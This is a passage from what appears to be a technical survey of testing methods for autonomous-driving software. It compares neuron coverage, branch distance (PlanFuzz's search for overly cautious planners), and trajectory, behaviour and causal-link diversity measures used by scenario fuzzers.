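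*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage for 15 neural networks, three of which steer a car from camera images. Ten randomly chosen inputs covered all of the Python code for every network, and for most networks a single input was enough.

Neural networks are replacing hand-written driving rules to varying degrees. Autoware's neural planner is optional, but three of the six systems in the ScenarioFuzz experiments are end-to-end designs based on neural networks, which combine perception, planning and control. These three (LAV, Transfuser and NEAT) are academic projects.

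Even these systems contain ordinary code around the network. Wang, Li and colleagues found problems in the part of LAV that converts the network's predicted path into control signals. Code coverage can show whether tests have reached the branches of such code, but not whether they have made the network produce different kinds of path.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test:

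neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test) / (all neurons)

Testers usually rescale the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1 so that neurons can be compared. They assume that each neuron responds to a different feature of the input, so tests that activate more neurons exercise more of what the network learned.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. For the same input, four neurons exceed a threshold of 0, giving 67% coverage, but only one exceeds 0.75, giving 17%.

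With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that covered all the code of the steering networks covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of their neurons. Neuron coverage therefore leaves a search far more room to make progress than code coverage does. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost 100% of a network's neurons, and reports that unusual failures still appeared afterward. Different networks and thresholds probably explain much of the difference. A tester can choose a threshold that makes neuron coverage level off almost as quickly as code coverage.

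Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide their tool, DeepXplore. The tool starts with an input on which several networks agree, then gradually changes that input to make one network disagree with the others while activating neurons that earlier tests missed. Because a network's output changes smoothly with its input, the tool can calculate which small changes help most. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right towards the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

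Starting from 2,000 driving images, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each steering network. To see what neuron coverage contributed, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on images of handwritten digits with and without it:

| Run | Disagreements without neuron coverage | Disagreements with it | Average change to the image without it | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
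| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The last two columns add up the pixel differences between each new image and its original. Pei and colleagues treat a larger change as greater diversity, and argue that fewer but more varied disagreements are better than many with the same cause. That preference is reasonable, but the measure compares each image only with its original, so two new images could both be far from the original and almost identical to each other.

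There is evidence that neurons respond to the content of an image. In a small digit-recognition network, two images of the same digit activated 74 neurons in common on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. Neuron coverage therefore measures some kind of variety, but these figures don't show whether that variety helps find defects.

### Evidence against neuron coverage

The early results came from methods that both tried to activate more neurons and searched for inputs that would make the network fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the results were probably due to the search for failures. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) throughout the space that such coverage measures divide up, so a search for failures could succeed whether or not it raised coverage.

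Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons, which they could make stronger or weaker. They used it to generate 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which were steering networks. They then checked how neuron coverage related to three qualities of a test suite, in 64 results for each:

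| Quality | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of altered inputs that fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the inputs look | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's outputs are spread | 3 | 21 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage usually made the images less natural and often made the attacks less successful. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they don't conclude that it is useless. For a driving fuzzer, the loss of naturalness would be a serious drawback, because developers can dismiss a failure caused by an unrealistic scenario.

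Researchers have proposed many refinements. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that tests reach. Others measure how much the neuron activity produced by a test differs from the activity produced by the training data. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several such measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed. One measure, based on distance from the training data, had no statistically significant correlation with faults on any network or dataset it tested.

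Neural coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure, replaces thresholds with measurements of how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this creates a new problem, because adding tests can lower the result. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included.

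To keep the value from falling, NLC ignores tests that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5, whereas if +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and stays there. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same image tests 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. With code coverage, the order can affect which scenarios a fuzzer keeps, but the total for a fixed set of deterministic tests is the same in any order.

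NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. It adds up values from every layer, but the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in all the networks Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined. They accept that it could still help guide a search, where a tester only needs to know which inputs increase it.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also question how researchers judge these measures. NLC's designers assumed that a better measure should score a test set higher if it is more diverse or reveals more faults. But a test set of only rare cases might reveal many faults and leave normal operation untested. Kim and colleagues recommend checking measures against real faults, or against faults deliberately introduced into a network, and note that the field still lacks a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

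The most recent evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several neuron-coverage measures on them. Coverage rose with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the variety of categories in 30. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless random noise, so the measures mostly detected that an input was new. Using coverage to guide the search increased the number of adversarial examples by only a few percent.

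Some driving systems also use transformers, including Transfuser, which uses one to combine data from its sensors. But a drive consists of many frames, so neuron coverage would have to add up activity across hundreds of forward passes, as code coverage does with executed branches. Like code coverage, it would then ignore order and timing, so two drives that activated the same neurons at different moments could get the same coverage even if only one ended in a collision.

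## Guiding the search by distance to a decision in the code

A coverage-guided fuzzer cannot rank two tests that take the same branches, even if one of them came within a few centimetres of changing the planner's decision. Branch distance, an older idea from software testing, measures how close each test came. The instrumentation records both the outcome of a condition and the numbers it compares.

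### Branch distance

For the condition `a < b`, the branch distance is a − b. If b is 5, a test with a = 9 misses by 4 and a test with a = 6 misses by 1. Both make the condition false, but a search that prefers small distances will build on the second. McMinn (2004), in *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, credits Miller and Spooner with first combining real runs of a program with a numerical search. Korel extended their method in 1990 to work through a program one branch at a time. Other conditions have similar distances:

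| Condition the search wants to make true | Distance while it is false |
|---|---|
| a < b, or a ≤ b | a − b |
| a = b | the difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| A and B | the distance for A plus the distance for B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two distances |

A later variant sets the distance to zero once the condition is true and adds a small constant while it is false. Without the constant, a narrow miss, such as a = b when the target condition is a < b, would also score zero. *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) notes that, in practice, the tester has to instrument every condition to track its distance.

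The branch the search wants may lie behind other decisions. *SHIFT* (2026) combines both kinds of progress in one score, where lower is better:

F = AL + (1 − 1.001^(−d))

AL, the approach level, is the number of decisions still ahead when the test turned away from the target, and d is the branch distance at that point. The part in brackets is always below 1, so getting past one more decision counts for more than any reduction in branch distance.

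Suppose a search wants to reach the creep branch of the earlier stop-sign function, which runs when the ego vehicle has stopped and another car is less than four seconds away:

| Scenario | Condition it fails | Approach level | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: still moving at 8 m/s | speed of at most 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.0075 |
| C: stopped, next car 20 seconds away | gap below 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.0159 |
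| E: stopped, next car 6.3 seconds away | gap below 4 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.0023 |

Scenario E is the near miss that AFL's rule discards. It ranks best when scenarios are scored by distance, so the search would keep it and shorten the gap further. Gaps between four and six seconds cause a collision. If each mutation changes the gap by at most one second, the search can't get from above six seconds to below four without trying a gap in that range.

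The search would find this defect by luck, while trying to reach a branch that works correctly. Another scenario had already covered the creep branch, so a tool that runs a separate search for each uncovered branch would not have targeted it again. To find defects in code that tests have already covered, the tester needs a reason other than lack of coverage to choose a target.

### An empty lane that counts as blocked

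Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, applied branch distance to planners. Their fuzzer, PlanFuzz, looks for excessive caution, where the planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre for no good reason. Their main example is the code in Apollo 5.0 that checks whether the lane has room for the vehicle. In simplified form:

```
1  left  = position of the left lane line
2  right = position of the right lane line
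3  for each stationary obstacle:
4      if its centre is left of the lane's centre:
5          left = max(left, its right edge + 0.4)
6      else:
7          right = min(right, its left edge - 0.4)
8  if right - left < 2.11:
9      the lane is blocked
```

Positions are in metres, increasing to the right. The code keeps a margin of 0.4 metres from every obstacle, and the vehicle is 2.11 metres wide. Urban lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. If an obstacle sits just outside each lane line, the two margins leave 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres. That is less than the vehicle's width, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the vehicle then stops permanently.

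The branch distance for line 8 is right − left − 2.11. In this calculation, one obstacle touches the left line from outside, and the other is at three different distances from the right line:

| Distance from the right obstacle to the lane line (m) | Width left (m) | Branch distance (m) | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2.30 | 0.19 | free |
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 0.04 | free |
| 0 | 1.90 | −0.21 | blocked |

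The first two cases execute the same lines, but the distance shows that the second is much closer to the wrong decision.

Even the third case may add no coverage. A lorry parked in the middle of the lane also makes the condition on line 8 true, and in that case the planner is right. If an earlier scenario included such a lorry, the branch is already covered, and a fuzzer that keeps only scenarios with new coverage could discard the third case, which exposes the defect. This is an inference from the simplified code that Wan and colleagues published, and they did not test it.

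An oracle that flags every permanently stopped vehicle would not be enough either, because it would also flag the vehicle behind the lorry. Branch distance has the same weakness, since the lorry makes the condition true by a wide margin. A search guided by distance alone could fill the lane with obstacles.

### Planning invariants

PlanFuzz avoids this by adding only objects that should make no difference to the planner. Its oracle is a planning invariant, which specifies a driving situation, constraints on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain while the objects satisfy those constraints. For lane following, the invariant is that the vehicle doesn't stop if every object meets the constraint for its type:

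- A stationary obstacle must be entirely off the road. For every corner p of its outline, |l(p)| > w/2, where l(p) is the corner's sideways distance from the lane's centre and w is the lane's width.
- A pedestrian must stay off the road along the whole predicted path and must not be heading towards the lane.
- Another vehicle must either follow the ego vehicle at a safe distance, without going faster, or keep to a different lane.

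Wan and colleagues wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, several types of intersection, and parking. They based the constraints on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

The seeds are single frames from recorded drives. PlanFuzz adds objects to a frame, restores the planner's saved internal state and runs the planner on the result. The search doesn't need a simulator, so each test is far quicker than a simulated drive. PlanFuzz mutates only the added objects, and the ego vehicle's speed and the road stay as recorded.

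Random mutations often break the constraints, so PlanFuzz repairs each test before running it. If a mutation moves an obstacle sideways onto the road, PlanFuzz moves the obstacle to the far side of the road. This keeps the direction of the mutation, so the search can still reach varied positions.

### From a condition to a distance

The tester marks target lines in the source code that the planner should not reach while the invariant holds. In the lane example, the target is line 9. In other cases, it might be the call that creates a decision to stop.

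PlanFuzz then identifies the conditions that affect the target. It classifies a condition as critical if its outcome directly helps determine whether the target runs, as on line 8. The condition on line 4 is non-critical because it affects the target only through data. It determines which of the two limits an obstacle changes, and line 8 later compares those limits.

Each condition p has a control-flow distance, which PlanFuzz calculates before testing starts:

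CFD(p, T) = minᵢ Σ CFD(c), summed over the control steps c between p and target Tᵢ

T is the set of targets. In the lane example, the control-flow distance is 1 for line 8 and 2 for line 4.

The data-flow distance depends on the test. For a critical condition, it is

DFD(p) = n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · m/M

Here n₁ is the number of times the condition sent the program towards the target, and n₂ is the number of times it sent it away. The value m is the smallest difference between the compared numbers in this test, and M is the largest in the search so far. If the condition never runs, the data-flow distance is 1. Suppose line 8 runs once per test and M is 0.59 metres, the difference when both obstacles are far from the lane. The three obstacle positions then give distances of 0.32, 0.07 and 0.

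For a non-critical condition, PlanFuzz doesn't know which outcome would help, so it adds up the differences for both:

DFD(p) = n₁/(n₁ + n₂) · m₁/M₁ + n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · m₂/M₂

The subscripts 1 and 2 now stand for the condition's two outcomes. The total combines all the conditions, with a constant c that gives less weight to the non-critical ones:

distance = Σ CFD · DFD (critical) + c · Σ CFD · DFD (non-critical)

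The second sum matters in the lane example because the width check gives the same 0.19 metres for any right-hand obstacle more than 0.4 metres outside the line, so by itself it doesn't indicate which way to move a distant obstacle. Line 4 compares the obstacle's centre with the lane's centre, and that difference keeps shrinking as the obstacle gets closer.

Tracing data also helps when a condition tests a true-or-false variable set earlier, such as the one where Apollo stores the result of the width check. McMinn explains that such a condition gives a search no direction, because its distance can take only two values. PlanFuzz can follow the variable back to the comparison that set it.

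However, the difference can shrink while the search moves away from a solution. In one of McMinn's examples, a program sets r to 0 if d is 0 and to 1/d otherwise, and the search is for an input that makes r equal 0. Increasing a positive d brings r closer to 0, but it takes d further from 0, the only value that reaches the target.

Wan and colleagues moved one obstacle in the lane example and plotted both their measure and one based on the planner's output. The output-based measure changed only when the planner's decision did. A score based on the vehicle's motion would probably have the same problem, because the vehicle drives normally until the planner tells it to stop. Directed fuzzers, which try to reach a chosen line of code, generally count only the steps through the program to that line. Wan and colleagues calculate that this count would change only twice as the obstacles approached.

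PlanFuzz uses its distance in a genetic algorithm that selects the tests with the smallest distances as seeds for the next generation, then mutates their objects and swaps objects between the tests. A run ends when the planner reaches a target, or when the best score has not changed for 100 generations.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and an older version of Autoware. They recorded 40 drives' worth of situations in a simulator, which gave 28,789 frames to start from. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws:

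| Planner | Situation | Defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Lane following | Side margin too large for a narrow lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Lane change | Vehicles outside the target lane count as being in it | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Passing a blocking obstacle | Wrong judgement of whether to use the neighbouring lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocking obstacle | Probable bug in the check for a blocked view | Permanent stop |
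| Apollo | Traffic lights | Distance check too strict for a standing pedestrian | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Path check too strict for a pedestrian who is leaving | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Objects off the road count as waiting traffic | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Lane following | Side margin too large | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Lane following | Margin too large for vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |

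Wan and colleagues confirmed that the seven flaws in Apollo 5.0 were also in 6.0. All the Autoware recordings were of lane following, so the smaller number of flaws found in Autoware does not mean its planner was better.

A wrong decision in one frame might last only a fraction of a second, so Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in longer drives, more than ten times each, in a simulator running the whole driving stack. They also checked every flaw by hand and found no false alarms.

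The blocked-view flaw is probably a coding mistake. The other eight come from overly cautious settings or rules, which are harder to fix. In the lane example, a 2.11-metre-wide vehicle centred in a 2.7-metre lane has just under 0.3 metres on each side, less than the 0.4-metre margin. A smaller margin would let it through but might be unsafe at higher speeds, so Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that varies with speed. Calling the stop a defect is therefore a judgement that a vehicle should be able to drive through a clear lane with so little space, slowing down if necessary.

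### What the distance contributed

Wan and colleagues tested each component of PlanFuzz by comparing the full tool with three reduced versions. The first replaced the distance-guided search with random sampling but kept the constraints on objects. The second kept the distance-guided search but dropped the constraints. The third used neither and generated inputs with Protobuf-mutator, an existing tool that changes message fields according to the message format. Each version ran ten times, for 24 hours per run, from each of seven seeds that had already led PlanFuzz to the flaws.

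| Flaw | Full PlanFuzz (seconds) | Without the distance (seconds) | Without the constraints (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, lane width | 165 | 1,278 | 276 |
| Apollo, lane change | 19 | 21 | 117 |
| Apollo, use of the neighbouring lane | 16 | 34 | 53 |
| Apollo, blocked view | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Apollo, standing pedestrian | 47 | 92 | 167 |
| Apollo, leaving pedestrian | 35 | 78 | 148 |
| Apollo, stop sign | 45 | 119 | 208 |
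| Autoware, side margin | 53 | 193 | 327 |
| Autoware, other lanes | 37 | 57 | 188 |
| Average | 46 | 208 | 165 |

Removing the distance made the search 4.5 times slower on average, and the slowdown was statistically significant for seven of the nine flaws. Much of that average comes from the lane-width flaw. Excluding that flaw, the search averaged 32 seconds with the distance and 74 seconds without it, a factor of 2.4. It makes sense that the distance helps most with the lane-width flaw, because triggering it requires obstacles close to the lane on both sides at once, which random sampling rarely produces.

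Protobuf-mutator found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. Random sampling with the constraints found them all, typically within a few minutes, so protobuf-mutator's failure doesn't show that the distance is essential. But Wan and colleagues measured these times only on seeds they already knew could expose a flaw. A tester with thousands of frames doesn't know which ones can, so a faster search makes it practical to try more of them.

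None of the reduced versions combined the constraints with coverage guidance. The experiment therefore shows that distance is better than random sampling, but not how much better it is than coverage. That comparison would be easy to add because the harness already instruments the planner.

### The price of a target

PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, recorded drives, invariants and marked targets. Marking the targets took under an hour and fewer than 50 lines, but the researcher who did it knew the planning code well. The invariants take more thought, although a tester can reuse general constraints, such as the one for obstacles off the road, in many situations.

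The search finds only violations of the invariants it is given. Wan and colleagues' invariants cover excessive caution, so PlanFuzz would not report a planner that drives too close to a pedestrian. The search can also miss flaws that appear only on road layouts absent from the recordings, or stop early because every small change increases the distance.

Extending the method to collisions would be harder than writing more invariants, because no line of a planner's code creates a collision the way a line usually creates a stop decision. A planner can run its code for stopping behind a car and still produce a trajectory that brakes too late. A tester could add a check on the distance between the trajectory and the car and use it as the target, but the search would then be guided more by danger on the road than by closeness to a decision in the planner's code.

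Neural planners lack the hand-written conditions that PlanFuzz measures distance to. Wan and colleagues suggest replacing that distance with the network's gradient, which shows how small changes in the input affect the output. DeepXplore already uses gradients to guide its search.

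## Other measures of scenario diversity

Branch distance requires a target in the planner's code, which a tester can't choose without knowing where the planner might go wrong. Several fuzzers instead record how the vehicle drives, not which code runs. They keep a scenario if its drive differs enough from earlier ones, even if it came no closer to a failure, whereas DriveFuzz's score increases only for bad driving.

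### Where the vehicle drives

Security researchers at Baidu, the company behind Apollo, built the fuzzer ASF because they expected code coverage to reveal coding mistakes but not dangerous driving. In *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, they divide a rectangle on the map into blocks one metre square. ASF records which blocks the ego vehicle drives through and keeps a scenario if at least one of them is new.

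The test scene was a rectangle of about 124 by 62 metres with an intersection in the middle. The ego vehicle always had the same start and destination, and the fuzzer changed only the positions of the other vehicles. A new block therefore meant that the traffic had made Apollo take a different path.

In 40 runs, ASF covered more blocks than random fuzzing or AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool that searches for dangerous situations. It also found two collisions and a near-collision, while AV-Fuzzer found one near-collision and random fuzzing found nothing risky. These counts are small and come from a single scene.

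One of the collisions exposed a real defect. With stopped vehicles ahead and to the right, Apollo 5.0 planned a path through the left lane without checking the type of line between the lanes. It crossed a double yellow line and hit a traffic cone. Code coverage could not have revealed the missing check, but trajectory coverage increases when a vehicle goes somewhere unusual, such as the wrong side of the road.

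Trajectory coverage does not account for speed, timing or the other vehicles. It increases when a car drifts a metre sideways on an empty road, but not when a car narrowly misses a pedestrian while following a path that earlier tests already covered.

### Where the crashes happen

Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured the variety of failures rather than drives. Their fuzzer, CPS-Fuzz, tests autonomous racing software by changing the cars' speeds during a simulated lap. It records where each crash happens as a percentage of the lap.

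To calculate coverage, CPS-Fuzz places a bell curve with an area of 1 at the position of each crash. At every point on the track it takes the height of the tallest curve, and the score is the area under the resulting outline:

S = ∫ maxᵢ N(b; pᵢ, σ²) db, from b = 0 to b = 100

Here pᵢ is the position of crash i, and σ, the width of the curves, is 1% of the lap. Two crashes far apart score 2, two crashes 1% of the lap apart score 1.38, and two at the same place score 1. Crashes everywhere on the track would score about 40.

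CPS-Fuzz can add any run without a crash to the corpus, whatever the run's score, and it favours the seeds it has picked least often. In the chosen seed, it changes only the commands for the part of the track with the lowest score. This suits driving, because changing an early command can alter everything that follows.

Sheikhi and colleagues compared CPS-Fuzz with random fuzzing and two existing tools. Hypothesis generates inputs that might violate a stated property, here the absence of collisions. Atheris is a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python programs, based on libFuzzer. Each tool had five runs of 10,000 simulated seconds. The first three numeric columns are medians, and the last counts groups of nearby crashes plus isolated crashes.

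| Fuzzer | Tests | Share that crashed | Coverage score | Distinct groups of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS-Fuzz | 361 | 47% | 21.06 | 12 |
| Random | 499 | 84% | 16.34 | 4 |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 90% | 13.54 | 8 |
| Atheris | 635 | 44% | 3.28 | 1 |

Atheris found crashes only in the first 15% of the track. But it also mutates individual bits and bytes, which rarely changes a sequence of speed commands meaningfully, so the poor result may have little to do with code coverage. CPS-Fuzz had an advantage because it was guided by the same score that the experiment used to evaluate it. Its lead on the separate count of groups is therefore better evidence that its crashes were more varied.

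This measure of variety is based only on location, so two crashes at the same bend count as nearly identical even if the ego vehicle caused one and another car caused the other.

### How the vehicle moves

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) compares the ego vehicle's motion over the whole drive. It samples measurements such as speed and heading every tenth of a second. For each one-second window, it calculates eight statistics per measurement, including the average, the range and how much the measurement fluctuates. A clustering algorithm then sorts the windows into ten groups with similar motion, so a drive becomes a sequence of group labels, such as steady driving, steady driving, braking, stopped.

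The distance between two drives is the share of labels that differ:

distance = (mismatched labels + difference in length) / length of the longer sequence

BehAVExplor keeps a scenario if this distance to every drive already in the corpus exceeds 0.4. It also keeps a scenario that comes closer than its parent did to a failure, which means a collision, crossing a forbidden line or not reaching the destination. The fuzzer more often picks seeds whose mutations fail or come close to failing, and it makes smaller changes to those seeds.

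Cheng and colleagues ran it on Apollo 6.0 for 12 hours at a time, with five runs for each of four driving tasks. They sorted the failures by hand into kinds, such as a collision caused by changing lanes too aggressively. This table gives the average number of kinds per run:

| Task | Random fuzzing | BehAVExplor without behaviour diversity | Full BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through an intersection | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
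| Left turn at an intersection | 4.8 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Following a lane | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Changing lanes | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The version of the fuzzer without behaviour diversity found the most failures on every task, but fewer kinds of failure than even random fuzzing. Once it found a way to make Apollo fail, it apparently kept producing variations of the same failure. This is some of the clearest evidence that a diversity measure helps, because the two versions differ only in whether they use behaviour diversity, and the team counted kinds of failure separately from behaviour distance. However, two kinds of failure can still come from the same defect.

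Because BehAVExplor compares labels second by second, a delay can look like new behaviour. If two vehicles make the same series of manoeuvres but one waits three seconds longer at the start, most of their labels may not line up. Cheng and colleagues considered a method that stretches one sequence to match the other, but rejected it because it would treat following a slow car the same as driving normally.

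### What surrounds the vehicle

The ego vehicle can also move in the same way through very different traffic. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) takes the surroundings into account, but only those that the vehicle could physically reach. It computes this region from the vehicle's current state and dynamics, and uses the sensor readings to describe what is inside it. It replaces the exact readings with a simplified geometric shape so that small differences don't count.

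For instance, a vehicle travelling at 5 metres a second covers 10 metres in two seconds, and one at 15 metres a second covers 30. If a parked car is 20 metres ahead, only the faster vehicle would reach it in that time. PhysCov would give the two vehicles different descriptions, even though their sensors detect the same car at the same distance.

PhysCov measures the coverage of a set of tests, but a fuzzer could also use it to choose seeds by keeping scenarios that produce new descriptions. In a study of two autonomous vehicles in two simulators, Hildebrandt and colleagues found a high positive correlation between PhysCov and the number of crashes. Running more tests tends to increase both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that choosing scenarios by PhysCov would find more crashes. PhysCov could also overlook a fast car approaching from outside the region the ego vehicle can reach.

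*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) turns each moment of recorded or simulated traffic into a graph, where the nodes are road users and the edges record which one is ahead, in a neighbouring lane or oncoming. When a car cuts in, its edge changes from neighbour to leader. A tester can compare the graphs with a list of typical situations, or train a neural network to place similar graphs close together and look for gaps. A fuzzer could keep scenarios that fill the gaps, although a graph of a single moment does not show what the planner did next.

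### Links from scene to action

Causal-Fuzzer, the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, records both the scene and the planner's response. It divides the space within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 32 areas, formed by eight sectors and four rings. At each moment, it records which areas contain another vehicle and which of five actions the ego vehicle is taking: accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or continuing as before. It uses two more entries to record whether the ego vehicle or another vehicle has caused a collision.

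A statistical method uses these 39 yes-or-no values, recorded over a whole drive, to estimate which ones influence which others. For example, it might link a car directly ahead to braking. The set of links from scene to action represents the drive. The fuzzer keeps a non-failing scenario in the corpus if its links differ enough from earlier ones and it comes closer to a failure than its parent. It also keeps scenarios that fail and those with new links to collisions. The links guide the choice of mutations too, so the fuzzer more often changes the vehicles that seem to influence the ego vehicle most.

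The experiment used Apollo 7.0 and four driving tasks, with two ten-hour runs per task. DoppelTest, one of the tools compared, runs several copies of Apollo against each other. The averages were:

| Fuzzer | Failures | Distinct sets of scene-to-action links | Distinct sets that include a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 111.1 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 132.6 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 150.1 | 5.5 |
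| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 183.3 | 12.9 |

The paper calls the second column of figures "testing sufficiency" and the third "violation diversity". It reports gains over the best competitor of 22.06% in testing sufficiency and 134.09% in violation diversity, but both gains are relative to DoppelTest. AV-Fuzzer was the best competitor on violation diversity, and the gain over it is about 91%.

Covering more links did not always mean finding more failures. On a straight road, random fuzzing produced 181 sets of links and 7 failures, while Causal-Fuzzer produced 155.5 sets and 110 failures. The choice of mutations seems to have mattered more than the choice of seeds. Failures fell from 98.4 to 71.8 without feedback from new links, and to 52.6 with random mutations.

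Some of the links are also probably not causal. The statistical method assumes that the random part of each value varies continuously, but these values can only be 0 or 1. In checks on 200 scenarios, the links were consistent with the recorded data, but this doesn't show that a car in one area made the planner brake.

### Two drives with the same branch coverage

The planner described earlier starts braking 20 metres from a stationary car. If the ego vehicle starts 50 metres from the car, at 5 metres a second in one drive and 15 in another, both drives take the same branches, but the first ends in a gentle stop and the second in an emergency stop.

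Trajectory coverage does not distinguish a gentle stop from an emergency stop when both vehicles cross the same blocks. If the fuzzer runs the gentle stop first, it discards the emergency stop.

Behaviour distance distinguishes the slow drive from the fast one. For simplicity, each second gets one label here. The slow drive has six labels for slow driving and eight for gentle braking, while the fast drive has two for fast driving and about three for hard braking. None of the first five labels match, and the slow drive has nine more labels, so the distance is (5 + 9)/14 = 1, the maximum.

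Scene-to-action links probably do not distinguish the two drives. In both, the stationary car occupies the same areas in front of the ego vehicle as the ego vehicle approaches. The ego vehicle continues as before until it is 20 metres away, then brakes. Causal-Fuzzer counts any deceleration above 0.1 as braking, so it does not distinguish a gentle stop from an emergency stop.

In the earlier stop-sign example, however, the ego vehicle crosses in the same way whether the next car is 20 seconds away or 6.3, so neither trajectory coverage nor behaviour distance separates the near miss from the other drive. If the other car travels at 10 metres a second, it comes within 50 metres of the ego vehicle during the crossing only in the near miss.

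| Measure | Braking from 5 or 15 m/s | Crossing with the next car 20 or 6.3 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | same | same |
| Trajectory coverage | same | same |
| Behaviour distance | different | same |
| Scene-to-action links | probably the same | possibly different |

The last entry is uncertain because the planner ignored the approaching car. The car occupied new areas, but if it had no detectable influence on the ego vehicle's actions, it produced no link. BehAVExplor might still keep the near miss under its other rule, because the vehicles came closer than in the safe crossing.

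### Whether a setting made a difference

Parameter coverage, like code coverage, measures what tests exercise inside the planner, but it tracks parameters instead of branches. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* that existing coverage criteria don't guarantee that tests exercise the different decisions a driving system can make. Those decisions often depend on parameters such as the weights in a cost function or the threshold in a rule. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes the result.

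Take the earlier optimizer that steers past a parked car, with a weight w on the part of the cost that penalizes passing too close:

cost = y² + w(y − d)²

The best sideways shift is y = wd/(1 + w). On an empty road, d is 0 and the vehicle stays in the centre of the lane whatever the weight, so the drive doesn't cover w. If d is 2 metres, doubling w from 1 to 2 increases the shift from 1 metre to 1.33 metres, so this drive does cover w, even though the optimizer runs the same lines of code as on the empty road.

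Parameter coverage can also distinguish scenarios that execute the same branches. In one scenario, Apollo refused a lane change because the lanes were eight centimetres too far apart. Raising its tolerance from 0.3 metres to 0.4 would have reversed the decision, so the scenario covers that parameter. If the lanes were ten metres apart, Apollo would refuse at either tolerance, and the scenario would not cover the parameter.

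Covering a setting doesn't show that its value is right. The vehicle in the optimizer example has to shift by 1.2 metres to avoid scraping the parked car, which requires a weight of at least 1.5. A test at the original weight of 1 would cover the weight and still end in a scrape, which only an oracle would report. Whether a scenario covers a setting also depends on how much the setting is changed. Raising Apollo's tolerance to 0.35 metres would not have changed its decision, so the same scenario would not have counted as covering the tolerance.

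A fuzzer can search for scenarios in which an uncovered parameter affects the plan. Laurent, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) did this for weights in *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation*.

Checking each parameter takes at least one extra run, and more if the results vary. With 50 parameters and five repeats of each version, a single scenario needs 255 simulations, or more than four hours at a minute each. Replaying a recorded frame through the planner alone would take about 11 seconds for all 51 versions at the speed Huai and colleagues measured, but it would show only a parameter's immediate effect on the trajectory, not how small differences add up over a drive.

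### Choices that decide what counts as new

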